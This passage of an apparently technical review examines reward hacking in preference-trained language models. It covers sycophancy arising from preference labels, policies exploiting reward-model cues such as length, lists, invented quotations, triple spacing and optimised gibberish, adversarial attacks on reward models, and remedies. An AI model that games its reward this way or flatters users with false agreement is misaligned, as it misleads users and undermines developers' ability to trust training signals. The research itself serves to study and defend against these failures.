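The weight was positive only for Gemma 3 12B. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. *From Constitutions to Control* treats the positive weight as a bias in the labels, which is the natural reading. But a regression with 89 overlapping criteria can also give one of them a positive weight because it stands in for something the others measure badly, such as warmth. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results support label bias, since their language-model judges chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did.

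### When optimisation makes a policy more sycophantic

Shapira and colleagues work out exactly how optimisation changes the chance that a policy endorses a false belief. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing with the user on a given prompt. Write m₁ for the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ for the average over its correcting answers, and Z for the average over all of them. The probability of agreeing then changes by

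$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor p(1−p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always corrects the user. A lead of 0.24 points at β = 0.1 raises a policy from 50% to 92%, but it raises a policy that started at 1% to only about 10%. Knowledge acquired before preference training therefore gives some protection against a biased reward.

The exponential also gives extra weight to rare answers with very high scores. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 0, 99% of agreeing answers score −0.1, and the other 1% are charming enough to score 1. Agreeing answers score lower on average, so a developer who compared only average scores would expect agreement to become less common. A policy that starts out agreeing 50% of the time does fall to 48% at β = 1, but it rises to 99.5% at β = 0.1.

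Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions, told a language model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with the reward models. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. They then ran best-of-N on answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

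Much of this result follows from the method, because best-of-N returns the highest-scoring answer, but it does show that a reward model's preference carries over from one model's answers to another's. The correction received the higher reward on most prompts. Whether a policy becomes more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the size of the score differences.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. Best-of-N sampling with up to 32 answers made a policy less likely to adopt the user's wrong answers or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem. During reinforcement learning, the policy repeated such attributions more often, and its feedback depended more on what the user liked. The policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

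In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after complaints that it was sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, an OpenAI report attributed such a regression to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. If those signals were users' immediate reactions, they came from the people being flattered, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering advice more highly. A reward model that fitted such reactions better would have made the problem worse. This is a developer's explanation of one incident, not a controlled comparison, but it attributes the problem to what the training rewarded and does not require a non-robust feature.

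### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference labels may matter less than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr et al., 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3). The table gives my averages over the three families. Supervised fine-tuning, the second stage, trains a model to imitate example answers.

 

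| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates, defers to or accepts the framing of someone seeking advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model family and test, by an average of 4.2 points. It lowered the score in four others, and across all nine the score rose by an average of 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on opinions and advice. Acceptance of the user's framing was already common in the base models, which fits its absence from the preference labels.

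Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data lay further along this direction than the rejected ones. So the labels favoured agreement, even though training on them changed behaviour little. One possible reason is the factor p(1−p). After fine-tuning, SmolLM3 already sided with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

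The largest late increase was an 11.7-point rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions during reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This stage follows preference training, and answers normally earn reward in it by passing an automatic check, so preference labels are unlikely to have caused the rise.

These results limit what the hypothesis can explain, but they don't test it on reward models. The three model families learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model to exploit, and none of the models has more than eight billion parameters. Larger, preference-trained models also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human preferences may have influenced that data indirectly.

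*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reported a different result for base models, based on 13 checkpoints from five lineages. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every model with later training. The two studies used different objections and scoring, and base models are hard to test because they often continue a conversation instead of answering. Neither study shows that preference training in particular is the cause.

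Yao and colleagues also report that when the objection names an alternative answer, most of the later models give up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. A model that deferred sensibly to a usually correct user would give up firmly held answers less often, so these models learned a cruder rule than the one in the 80% example.

### Would better-informed raters choose differently?

If raters prefer agreement for its own sake, it is a rater-favoured cue, and the original hypothesis doesn't cover it. Agreement would still correlate with the label after a policy adds more of it, so even a reward model that had learned the labels perfectly would reward it. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preference distribution, not a failure of reward modelling.

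A defender of the hypothesis can reply that raters choose sycophantic answers because they lack the time or knowledge to spot the errors. With better information, they would label the same answers differently, which would show that agreement is a proxy cue.

For false claims, the indirect evidence supports this reply. The crowd workers who judged the misconceptions did not hold them, so the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them. They chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This looks more like being fooled than preferring agreement, since a preference for agreement should have shown up on the easy misconceptions too. The experiment suggested for hedging, in which some raters see the verified answer, would test this directly. Letting raters check answers themselves may not be enough, because Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers could search the web and still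 missed most of the errors in authoritative-sounding answers.

The reply is weaker for validation. Participants who discussed their own conflicts knew more about those conflicts than any annotator could, and they still rated the sycophantic model more highly. They may have lacked the other person's side of the story, which the sycophantic model was less likely to bring up, but an annotator with unlimited time could not look that up either.

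Who does the labelling may matter more than how much they know. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other readers judged that they had. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they were not at fault. The strangers on Reddit were evidently willing to withhold that reassurance, but they were voting on the conduct and might still have preferred a gentle answer to a blunt one.

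Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because that person shares any mistaken belief in the prompt. The conjecture is compatible with the strong preference for agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. A direct test would have the author of each prompt and a stranger label the same pairs of answers.

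Recruiting varied annotators would not necessarily solve the problem. Ng and colleagues' guarantee fails if one unwanted factor sways every annotator, and it also requires every annotator to respond to every factor that matters. On a hard factual question, annotators who cannot tell whether a claim is true do not respond to its truth, so accuracy does not meet the second condition. These are also the questions where annotators are most likely to prefer a sycophantic answer.

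## Exploits that no pattern in the preference data explains

Preference data constrain a reward model's scores only for answers similar to those in the data. The model also scores other text, and those scores depend on the language model it started from, its random starting weights and the order of its training pairs. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. Some of these functions will give high scores to bad answers even though no pattern in the data favors them, and a policy trained hard enough against such a function may learn to produce those answers.

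The main alternative to the non-robust features hypothesis is that exploits come from model error, which better data on familiar kinds of answers would do little to fix.

### Tests that separate features from errors

An exploit based on a cue the reward model learned from its data should pass three tests that a model error should fail. First, other reward models trained separately on similar data should reward the cue too. Second, preferred and rejected answers in the data should differ in the cue. Third, a new reward model trained only on examples of the exploit should get better at predicting ordinary preferences, much as new image classifiers got better at classifying ordinary images in the relabelling experiment.

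Each test can mislead. A cue may fail to transfer because the second reward model was trained on different data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a reward model scored an answer containing the word "AI" above a similar answer without it 76.9% of the time. Four outside reward models more often preferred the version without the word. They had learned from other data, so their disagreement doesn't show whether the first model's preference came from its labels.

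A search of the preference labels can find a cue only if it can describe that kind of cue. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface patterns that separate preferred from rejected answers, without using a reward model. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, it found that apologetic refusals were very strongly associated with the preferred answer. On the questions about following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate patterns held up. *UNMASK* acknowledges that those labels may still contain a pattern it could not describe.

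### Reward models that agree until a policy exploits them

The main early evidence comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five runs differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, again with different seeds. For each task and size, this gave 25 reward models trained on the same labels.

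The largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out pairs, averaging 69.2% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But given the same 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining scored different ones highest more than half the time. Many of those answers were probably close in quality, so this disagreement alone is weak evidence of exploitation.

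Each reward model gave its own top-rated answers higher scores than the other reward models did. The gap was much wider when the other models had been pretrained differently, and it did not disappear in larger models. Reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries increased the differences between the reward models' rankings of a policy's answers, especially when the divergence penalty was weak.

This part of the study supports model error as the explanation. If two reward models learned from the same labels and only one overrates an answer, a pattern in those labels cannot by itself explain the difference. The pattern could still contribute if only some of the reward models picked it up. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with their own measure for image classifiers.

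Bai and colleagues, who built HH-RLHF, had found a similar gap earlier. They trained two reward models on separate parts of their data, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. Both scores rose, but the gap between them grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this gap understates the problem, because the two reward models shared their pretraining data and probably some errors.

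### What ensembles fix and what they leave

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel many of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five reward models at a time, such as by taking the average or the median of their scores. When single reward models of the largest size chose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-N, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in their preference training reached 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in their pretraining reached 90%. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining also did best under reinforcement learning.

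The judge in those comparisons was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data. Exploitation appeared greater when the judge was a PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those data, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting model. PaLM 2's preferences may simply have been different, but the contrast suggests that the T5 judge shared some errors with the reward models it was used to evaluate.

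Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five exploits that survived in the ensembles.

| Task | Change in the policy's answers | Pattern in the preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Lists rose to about 50% of answers | Lists in about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the source doubled | Slight preference for copying |
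| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | None, because this task did not use preference pairs |

The feature hypothesis fits length and copying well. The labels favoured both, separately trained reward models rewarded both, and policies took both far beyond anything in the data. The hypothesis does not explain the factual summaries. Their reward models scored only whether the source supported the summary, and a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. This problem comes from what the developers chose to reward, so better-trained reward models would also have encouraged summaries that say less.

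Lists are a difficult case because they spread in policies trained against three of the five reward models and against the ensemble, yet they seem to have had no advantage in the labels. But a small advantage could be enough to make lists spread and still be hard to see. Suppose the starting model writes lists 8% of the time. At β = 0.1, a 56% preference for lists gives them a reward lead of 0.24 points, which is enough to raise this to 50%. If lists won 56% of the pairs in which only one answer had a list, they would be about two percentage points more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, assuming that the two answers in a pair use lists independently. At β = 0.02, a gap of 0.4 percentage points would be enough, and rounding could hide it. The labels can therefore rule out a cue as the explanation only for a given strength of optimisation.

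Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles fail because their members extrapolate in the same way far from the data, so they agree even where all of them are wrong. If so, when reward models agree in rewarding a cue, their agreement is good evidence that the cue is a predictive feature only if the labels also favour it.

Later results are consistent with this mixture of shared and separate errors. Wang and colleagues, who had found that policies trained against their Qwen and Llama proxies learned nearly opposite exploits, also tried rewarding each answer with the lower of the two proxies' scores. An exploit that raised only one score should then have gained little reward. The policy's answers grew to 728 tokens, and its win rate with a judge was 61.4%, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training. Reward models from different families often share length as a cue, so a policy is likely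 to exploit it once other exploits stop raising the reward.

Much of the later work that *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews aims to reduce the compute that ensembles need, for instance by attaching several scoring layers to one shared network or averaging the weights of several reward models. The T5 results suggest a drawback, since members that have more in common are likely to share more errors.

### Errors inherited from pretraining

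Reward models can also share a preference because they started from the same language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models by using each one to score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and words about individual achievement lower, than models built on Meta's Llama did. In one pair that shared a developer and preference data, the highest-scoring answer was "Love" for the Gemma version and "Freedom" for the Llama version.

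The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any preference training. To see whether training would remove it, Christian and colleagues trained Gemma and Llama reward models on the same data with the same settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. On another dataset, roughly 100,000 pairs seemed enough to close most of it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Gemma and Llama models after that many pairs.

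These results show that a reward model can keep a preference that didn't come from the labels, and that two Llama reward models may agree because both started from Llama. They don't show that pretraining causes any particular exploit, because one-word answers about values are very different from the answers that policies write. The T5 models in *Helping or Herding?* had separate pretraining runs but shared an architecture and a source of text, so they could still have inherited a preference for lists.

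A stricter test would compare reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different base models. The three Skywork V2 models that Fein and colleagues tested come close to this. They share a training pipeline, but two are built on Qwen and one on Llama. All three penalised hedging and often favoured answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. A quirk of one base model therefore probably didn't cause either behaviour, although Qwen and Llama may have learned similar tendencies from similar text.

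### Searching for disagreement

Bukharin and colleagues found different weaknesses in different reward models. For example, only the Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. This variety is weaker evidence for model error than it seems, because it depends partly on how their method, Adv-RM, selects its examples.

Adv-RM trains a policy to attack a target reward model R₁ with the help of a second reward model R₂. Whenever an answer scores above the target's average for ordinary answers to the prompt, the policy receives

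$$R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y)$$

Bukharin and colleagues set λ to between 8 and 12, so a point from the second model lowers the policy's reward far more than a point from the target raises it. An answer that both models wrongly score highly therefore gets a low reward. They then keep only answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly, so they would rarely keep a shared exploit, such as padding that raises both scores. They acknowledge that the method can miss errors that all the reward models make.

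This selection also affects their transfer test. They found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. But they used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as R₂ when attacking the other two, so those attacks were trained not to fool it. Attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model are more informative, because they used a different R₂ and still failed to transfer to the 340-billion-parameter model.

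Their most useful evidence comes from a synthetic experiment in which a gold reward model supplied the labels. The target and the second model shared a base model and preference data and differed only in the order of training. Adv-RM still found successful attacks for all 128 test prompts. Each attack scored above average on the target but among the worst ordinary answers on the gold model. No pattern in the labels favoured those answers, or at least none that the second model had also learned. Model errors therefore exist even when two reward models are trained almost identically.

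These exploits seem to be much less common in ordinary optimisation. Bukharin and colleagues also trained a policy against the target reward model in the usual way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. By the same standard, its answers were successful attacks on only 1.3% of the test prompts. Most of its answers were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. In that setting, a policy trained simply to score highly was more likely to exploit a familiar cue than one of the errors that Adv-RM finds.

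### An audit of a leading reward model

A search that doesn't require disagreement between reward models can find both kinds of exploit. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model look at scored answers and propose properties that seemed to earn a high reward. Other language models then rewrote answers with and without each property. A property counted as a bias if the reward model scored answers with it higher on average while Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, preferred the versions without it. The search kept the most promising properties, generated variations of them and tested those.

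They applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Seventeen candidates reached the final test, and ten passed. The strangest was putting three spaces between words. It was found by chance, after a typo in one sampled answer prompted a search for other typographical faults. During the search, triple spacing raised the score by an average of 0.41 points in answers about political opinions, but the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.41 would mean that annotators prefer triple spacing about 60% of the time. The effect appeared on most conversational topics.

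The reward model also gave higher scores to answers with a short, unsourced quotation from a named official when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. In a broader test, invented details raised the score by 2.52 points, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time.

The preference for invented details could easily reflect a predictive feature of the preference data. When an event is real, answers that include names and quotations are usually better informed, and annotators who don't check these details will reward them whether or not the event is real. Policies trained against Wang and colleagues' Qwen proxy also learned to invent details, although those trained against their Llama proxy did not, so some reward models with different origins share this exploit.

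Triple spacing is a better candidate for model error, because it is hard to see why good answers would contain it. But extra spaces occur in aligned tables and code, which might be more common in preferred answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did not check the training labels in their main analysis, and they tested only the Skywork V2 family. Simple next steps would be to count extra spaces in the preferred and rejected answers, and to score the same pairs with reward models trained elsewhere. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also caution that a policy may never learn some of these exploits, because its starting model would almost never write that way.

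The audit suggests another possible explanation for the lists in *Helping or Herding?* Across a broad mixture of prompts, a list changed the Skywork model's score by an average of only 0.02 points, but on requests for how-to guides it added 2.30 points. If annotators also prefer lists for some questions and prefer answers without them for others, these preferences could cancel out in the data as a whole. A reward model that learned imperfectly which questions suit lists might then reward them too widely.

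Zhang and colleagues found that leading reward models can score optimised gibberish above good answers. This exploit is harder to classify. Random gibberish scores low, but that doesn't show whether the exploit relies on a predictive pattern in the preference data, because random noise rarely fools image classifiers either, whether or not their weakness comes from predictive features.

If the gibberish does exploit features, it may work like Goh's fragile image feature, by combining many fragments that each appear slightly more often in good answers. The fragments that worked against a Llama reward model differed from those that worked against a Qwen one, which is some evidence that the two models make different errors. But two searches can find different texts even when both models would score either text highly. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the text found for one model also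 scores highly on the other.

### The missing relabelling experiment

None of the reward-model studies described so far repeats the relabelling experiment, although it would give the most direct answer. Researchers would start with ordinary preference pairs and a trained reward model, A. In each pair, they would edit the rejected answer until A scored it above the preferred one, and independent judges would confirm that it was still worse. They would then label the edited answer as preferred, train a new reward model, B, on these pairs alone, and test B on unedited pairs with their original labels.

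This corresponds to the fixed-target version for images, because the visible content always points to the wrong label. In a random-target version, the researchers would toss a coin for each pair to decide which answer to edit and label as preferred, so the content would be unrelated to the label. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in both versions.

| B's accuracy on ordinary pairs | Likely explanation |
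|---|---|
| Above 50% in both versions | The edits contain patterns that really predict preferences |
| Above 50% with random targets only | The patterns are too weak to outweigh the content, or the edits also improved the answers |
| About 50% with random targets, below 50% with fixed ones | The edits exploit errors in A and contain nothing predictive |

The example of substance and padding shows why both versions are necessary. Suppose the edits only add padding, so the exploit is a real feature by construction. With random targets, the best linear score for the new labels would be right on 63% of ordinary pairs. With fixed targets, it would be right on about 56% if each edit added three units of padding, but only about 47% if each added two. B would have learned that length is good and substance is bad, and the second would lower its accuracy more than the first raised it. With fixed targets,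 accuracy above 50% is therefore strong evidence for a feature, but accuracy below 50% is only weak evidence against one.

B should have a different base model from A, so that the two don't inherit the same preferences. B would still start out knowing a lot about good writing, whereas the image classifiers learned only from the altered images. A useful control would be to train another copy of B on answers that a language model had rewritten without trying to raise A's score. If that copy did equally well, the rewriting would explain the result, rather than A's exploits.

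Researchers could run the experiment separately for each exploit. Answers selected by Adv-RM would make a natural comparison set, because the method already avoids answers that a second reward model rewards. If their high scores are simply errors, B should learn nothing useful from them, just as image classifiers learned nothing useful from adversarial examples that did not transfer. B should learn something about ordinary preferences from padded answers wherever annotators tend to choose longer answers. The result for triple spacing and gibberish is much harder to predict. Even if B learned something useful from an exploit, that would not show whether raters like the cue itself or whether it is only a proxy for something they like, since the cue would predict the original labels in both cases.

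## What happens when a cue is removed

Attempts to repair reward models also test the hypothesis. If a reward model uses a cue because it predicts the labels, removing the cue should lower accuracy on ordinary pairs, just as adversarial training lowered the accuracy of image classifiers on ordinary images. Ordinary training on data without the cue should produce a reward model that is harder to exploit, though policies should still exploit any other non-robust cues that remain. If most exploits instead come from model error, removing them should not lower accuracy, and removing familiar cues from the data should do little to prevent exploitation.

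### The cost of balancing length

The simplest way to stop a reward model from learning that longer is better is to balance its training data by length. Singhal and colleagues grouped preference pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in steps of 10 tokens. They discarded pairs until, for each size of difference, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. They also tried random pairing, which keeps all the original pairs and adds new ones. In each new pair, an answer that lost its original comparison is labeled as preferred over an answer to a different prompt.

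| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Accuracy, random pairing | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and reward, ordinary training | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Correlation, random pairing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was less accurate than always choosing the longer answer, which is right 55.7% of the time. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo et al., 2025) used the same method on the same dataset with a different base model, and accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%.

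Both accuracy losses are larger than ignoring length should cause. Under the normal approximation used earlier for the correlation between length and reward, the best score uncorrelated with length would still be right on about 60% of WebGPT pairs in the first experiment and 61% in the second. Balancing has to discard at least 11% of the WebGPT pairs and 26% of the RLCD pairs, which probably accounts for some of the extra loss. On RLCD, accuracy fell by seven points although the correlation with length hardly changed, so ignoring length can't explain that loss.

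Balancing can also overshoot. In the example of substance and padding, a reward model that ignored length would still tend to score longer answers higher, because substance makes answers longer. To bring the correlation between score and length to zero, the score would have to be m − l/2, which penalises length. Its accuracy is 63.4%, compared with 75.0% for a score that ignores length. A correlation near zero is therefore a poor target, and three of the four balanced reward models in these two studies ended up with correlations slightly below zero.

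Bu and colleagues blame the loss on questions that really need long answers. They split the test pairs according to how the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers compared. Balancing cut the error rate from 64.2% to 37.2% on the pairs they call length-neutral, but raised it from 19.5% to 44.3% on those they call length-sensitive. An error rate of 64.2% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the shorter answer was usually the preferred one in the length-neutral pairs. Part of the shift is therefore automatic, because any reward model that stops favouring length will do better on such pairs and worse on the rest.

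Their own remedy uses a network with one output that scores quality, another that scores length, and a third that sets how much length should count for a given prompt. Accuracy rose to 63.2%, a point above ordinary training. With GPT-4o as judge, the resulting policy beat the policy from ordinary training on 37% of prompts and lost on 28%, while the policy from balanced data won on 25% and lost on 45%. Length seems to be a useful cue on some prompts but not on others.

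Random pairing removed between a third and a half of the correlation with length without reducing accuracy. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because reducing the weight on a useful cue lowers accuracy much less than eliminating the cue. In the worked example, halving the weight on length lowers accuracy by less than one point, while removing length altogether lowers it by more than five. Two of the three reward models had also been giving length more weight than the labels justified, and removing that excess should not reduce accuracy.

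The effects on policies were less predictable. On Stack, the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its policy won 57% of comparisons against the ordinary policy and wrote shorter answers (148 tokens against 257). On RLCD, random pairing preserved accuracy and reduced the correlation with length, but the resulting policy wrote longer answers than the ordinary policy (112 tokens against 94) and won only 44% of the time.

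### Ordinary training on cleaned data

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, expanded random pairing into a four-step method. It targets what they call artifacts, properties of answers that are unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase.

1. Shuffle the dataset twice and line up the copies, so that each prompt has its own two answers and four answers to other prompts.
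2. Form all 15 pairs of these six answers. One is the original pair, eight contain one answer to the prompt and one stray answer, and six contain two stray answers.
3. Keep the original label for the original pair. In the eight mixed pairs, the answer to the prompt wins, even if it lost its original comparison. Two stray answers tie.
4. Run an ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs, and keep those where its predicted probability is wrong by at least 0.2.

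Before the filtering in the last step, the mixed pairs balance every artifact exactly. Half of the winners are answers that annotators originally preferred, and so are half of the losers. If preferred answers tend to be long, long answers appear equally often among winners and losers. The ties go further by penalising any preference between two irrelevant answers. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset breaks the link between artifact and label. But the dataset still includes the original pairs, in which the link survives, so the method reduces a cue's usefulness without eliminating it.

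They applied this to 700,000 preference pairs, expanding the set to 2.4 million, and trained a model based on Gemma 2 9B. The model reads both answers together and returns the probability that one is better, so it isn't strictly a reward model. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
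| Enlarged data | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

The average rose, but accuracy on reasoning fell by four points. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. The hypothesis would explain the loss if a property that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as whether code looks complete, had helped the model predict the labels there, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

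Policies also improved. Direct preference optimization on pairs chosen by the new model produced answers averaging 1,723 characters, compared with 2,416 when the ordinary model chose the pairs. The win rate against GPT-4 rose from 41.1% to 43.3%, or from 33.5% to 52.5% after a statistical correction for length. The second gain is much larger partly because the correction favours shorter answers.

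The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues deliberately added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. This gives the phrase a usefulness of about 0.32 under the definition for pairs. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a language model's answers and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The reward model trained on the enlarged data chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

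This is the closest counterpart to training on the rebuilt images, because the training recipe stayed the same and only the data changed. The new dataset was also more than three times as big, but extra data alone would not obviously teach a model to ignore a phrase that had appeared only in preferred answers. The method doesn't address sycophancy, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on the prompt. Agreement therefore isn't an artifact in this sense, and the added pairs don't balance it.

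Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs for one cue at a time. They took pairs from Skywork in which neither answer had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labeled as rejected. They then trained the existing reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. The models' disagreement with people on the study's counterfactual pairs fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

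The average combines opposite results for different cues. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The added pairs always put the cue on the losing side, so they train the reward model to penalise the cue rather than ignore it. This helps when people dislike the cue, but people strongly preferred structure, so penalising it moves the model away from their preferences. GPT-4o wrote both the added pairs and the test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the reward model recognising GPT-4o's rewriting style.

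A more balanced design would also include pairs that don't penalise the cue. For length, *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* uses both pairs with similar content but different lengths and pairs with similar lengths but different content. It reports less length bias and more concise policies.

### Adding the exploits to the training data

Adversarial training can remove exploits that nobody has named. Bukharin and colleagues paired each answer from their attack, Adv-RM, with an ordinary answer that the target reward model had scored above average. They labelled the ordinary answer as preferred, added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

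Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual, although in the synthetic experiment their best quality was only slightly higher. The procedure used about three times the computing power of ordinary RLHF. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made policies worse, perhaps because the attacks resemble one another.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, whereas adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 4.5 points. The difference makes sense if these attacks mostly exploit model error, since Adv-RM tends to avoid cues that two reward models share, and removing an error that predicts nothing doesn't lower accuracy. Reward models trained on RRM's enlarged data also held up better than ordinary ones, but not for as long as those retrained on attacks, so balancing familiar artifacts apparently leaves some errors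 in place.

### Deleting a direction inside the network

Other remedies leave the data alone and edit a finished reward model. As described for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues delete the direction that separates a network's activations on texts with a cue from those on texts without it. Writing p for that direction, rescaled to length one, they replace each activation h with

$$h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

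where α = 1 deletes the whole component along p. Because the reward is a linear function of these last-layer activations, with weights w, full deletion is equivalent to replacing w with w − (pᵀw)p. The edited reward model no longer responds to anything that lies along the direction, whether it was bias or information.

Deleting the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3% across five reward models, while deleting the hedging direction left it at 70.1%. With best-of-64 on grade-school mathematics, the length deletion raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Several of the models penalised length in mathematics, so the edit often removed a penalty on length rather than a preference for it. On general instructions, the length deletion improved length-corrected win rates for four of the five models.

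After the edit removed their general dislike of hedging, every reward model preferred the direct version of an answer on questions it had ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions it had got wrong. The models evidently already had some information about their own reliability, which the dislike of hedging had hidden.

Deleting too much destroys such information. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the correlation between the confidence label it preferred and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For the Skywork Llama model, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 even at α = 1. The preference for high confidence is partly a bias and partly sound judgement, in proportions that differ between models. As described earlier, agreement with the user could not be deleted cleanly.

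*HARVE* (2026) edits the final weights in a similar way but deletes several directions at once. It reports that the eight reward models fail less often on 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of exploit and keep their general ability. It also finds that several directions describe exploits better than isolated surface cues do, which suggests that fixing one cue at a time may miss a lot.

### A length penalty that raised confidence

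Lamparth and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether other cues take over. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps of reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
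|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Without the penalty, the policy's confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution and say that removing one cue redirects optimisation towards others that correlate with it.

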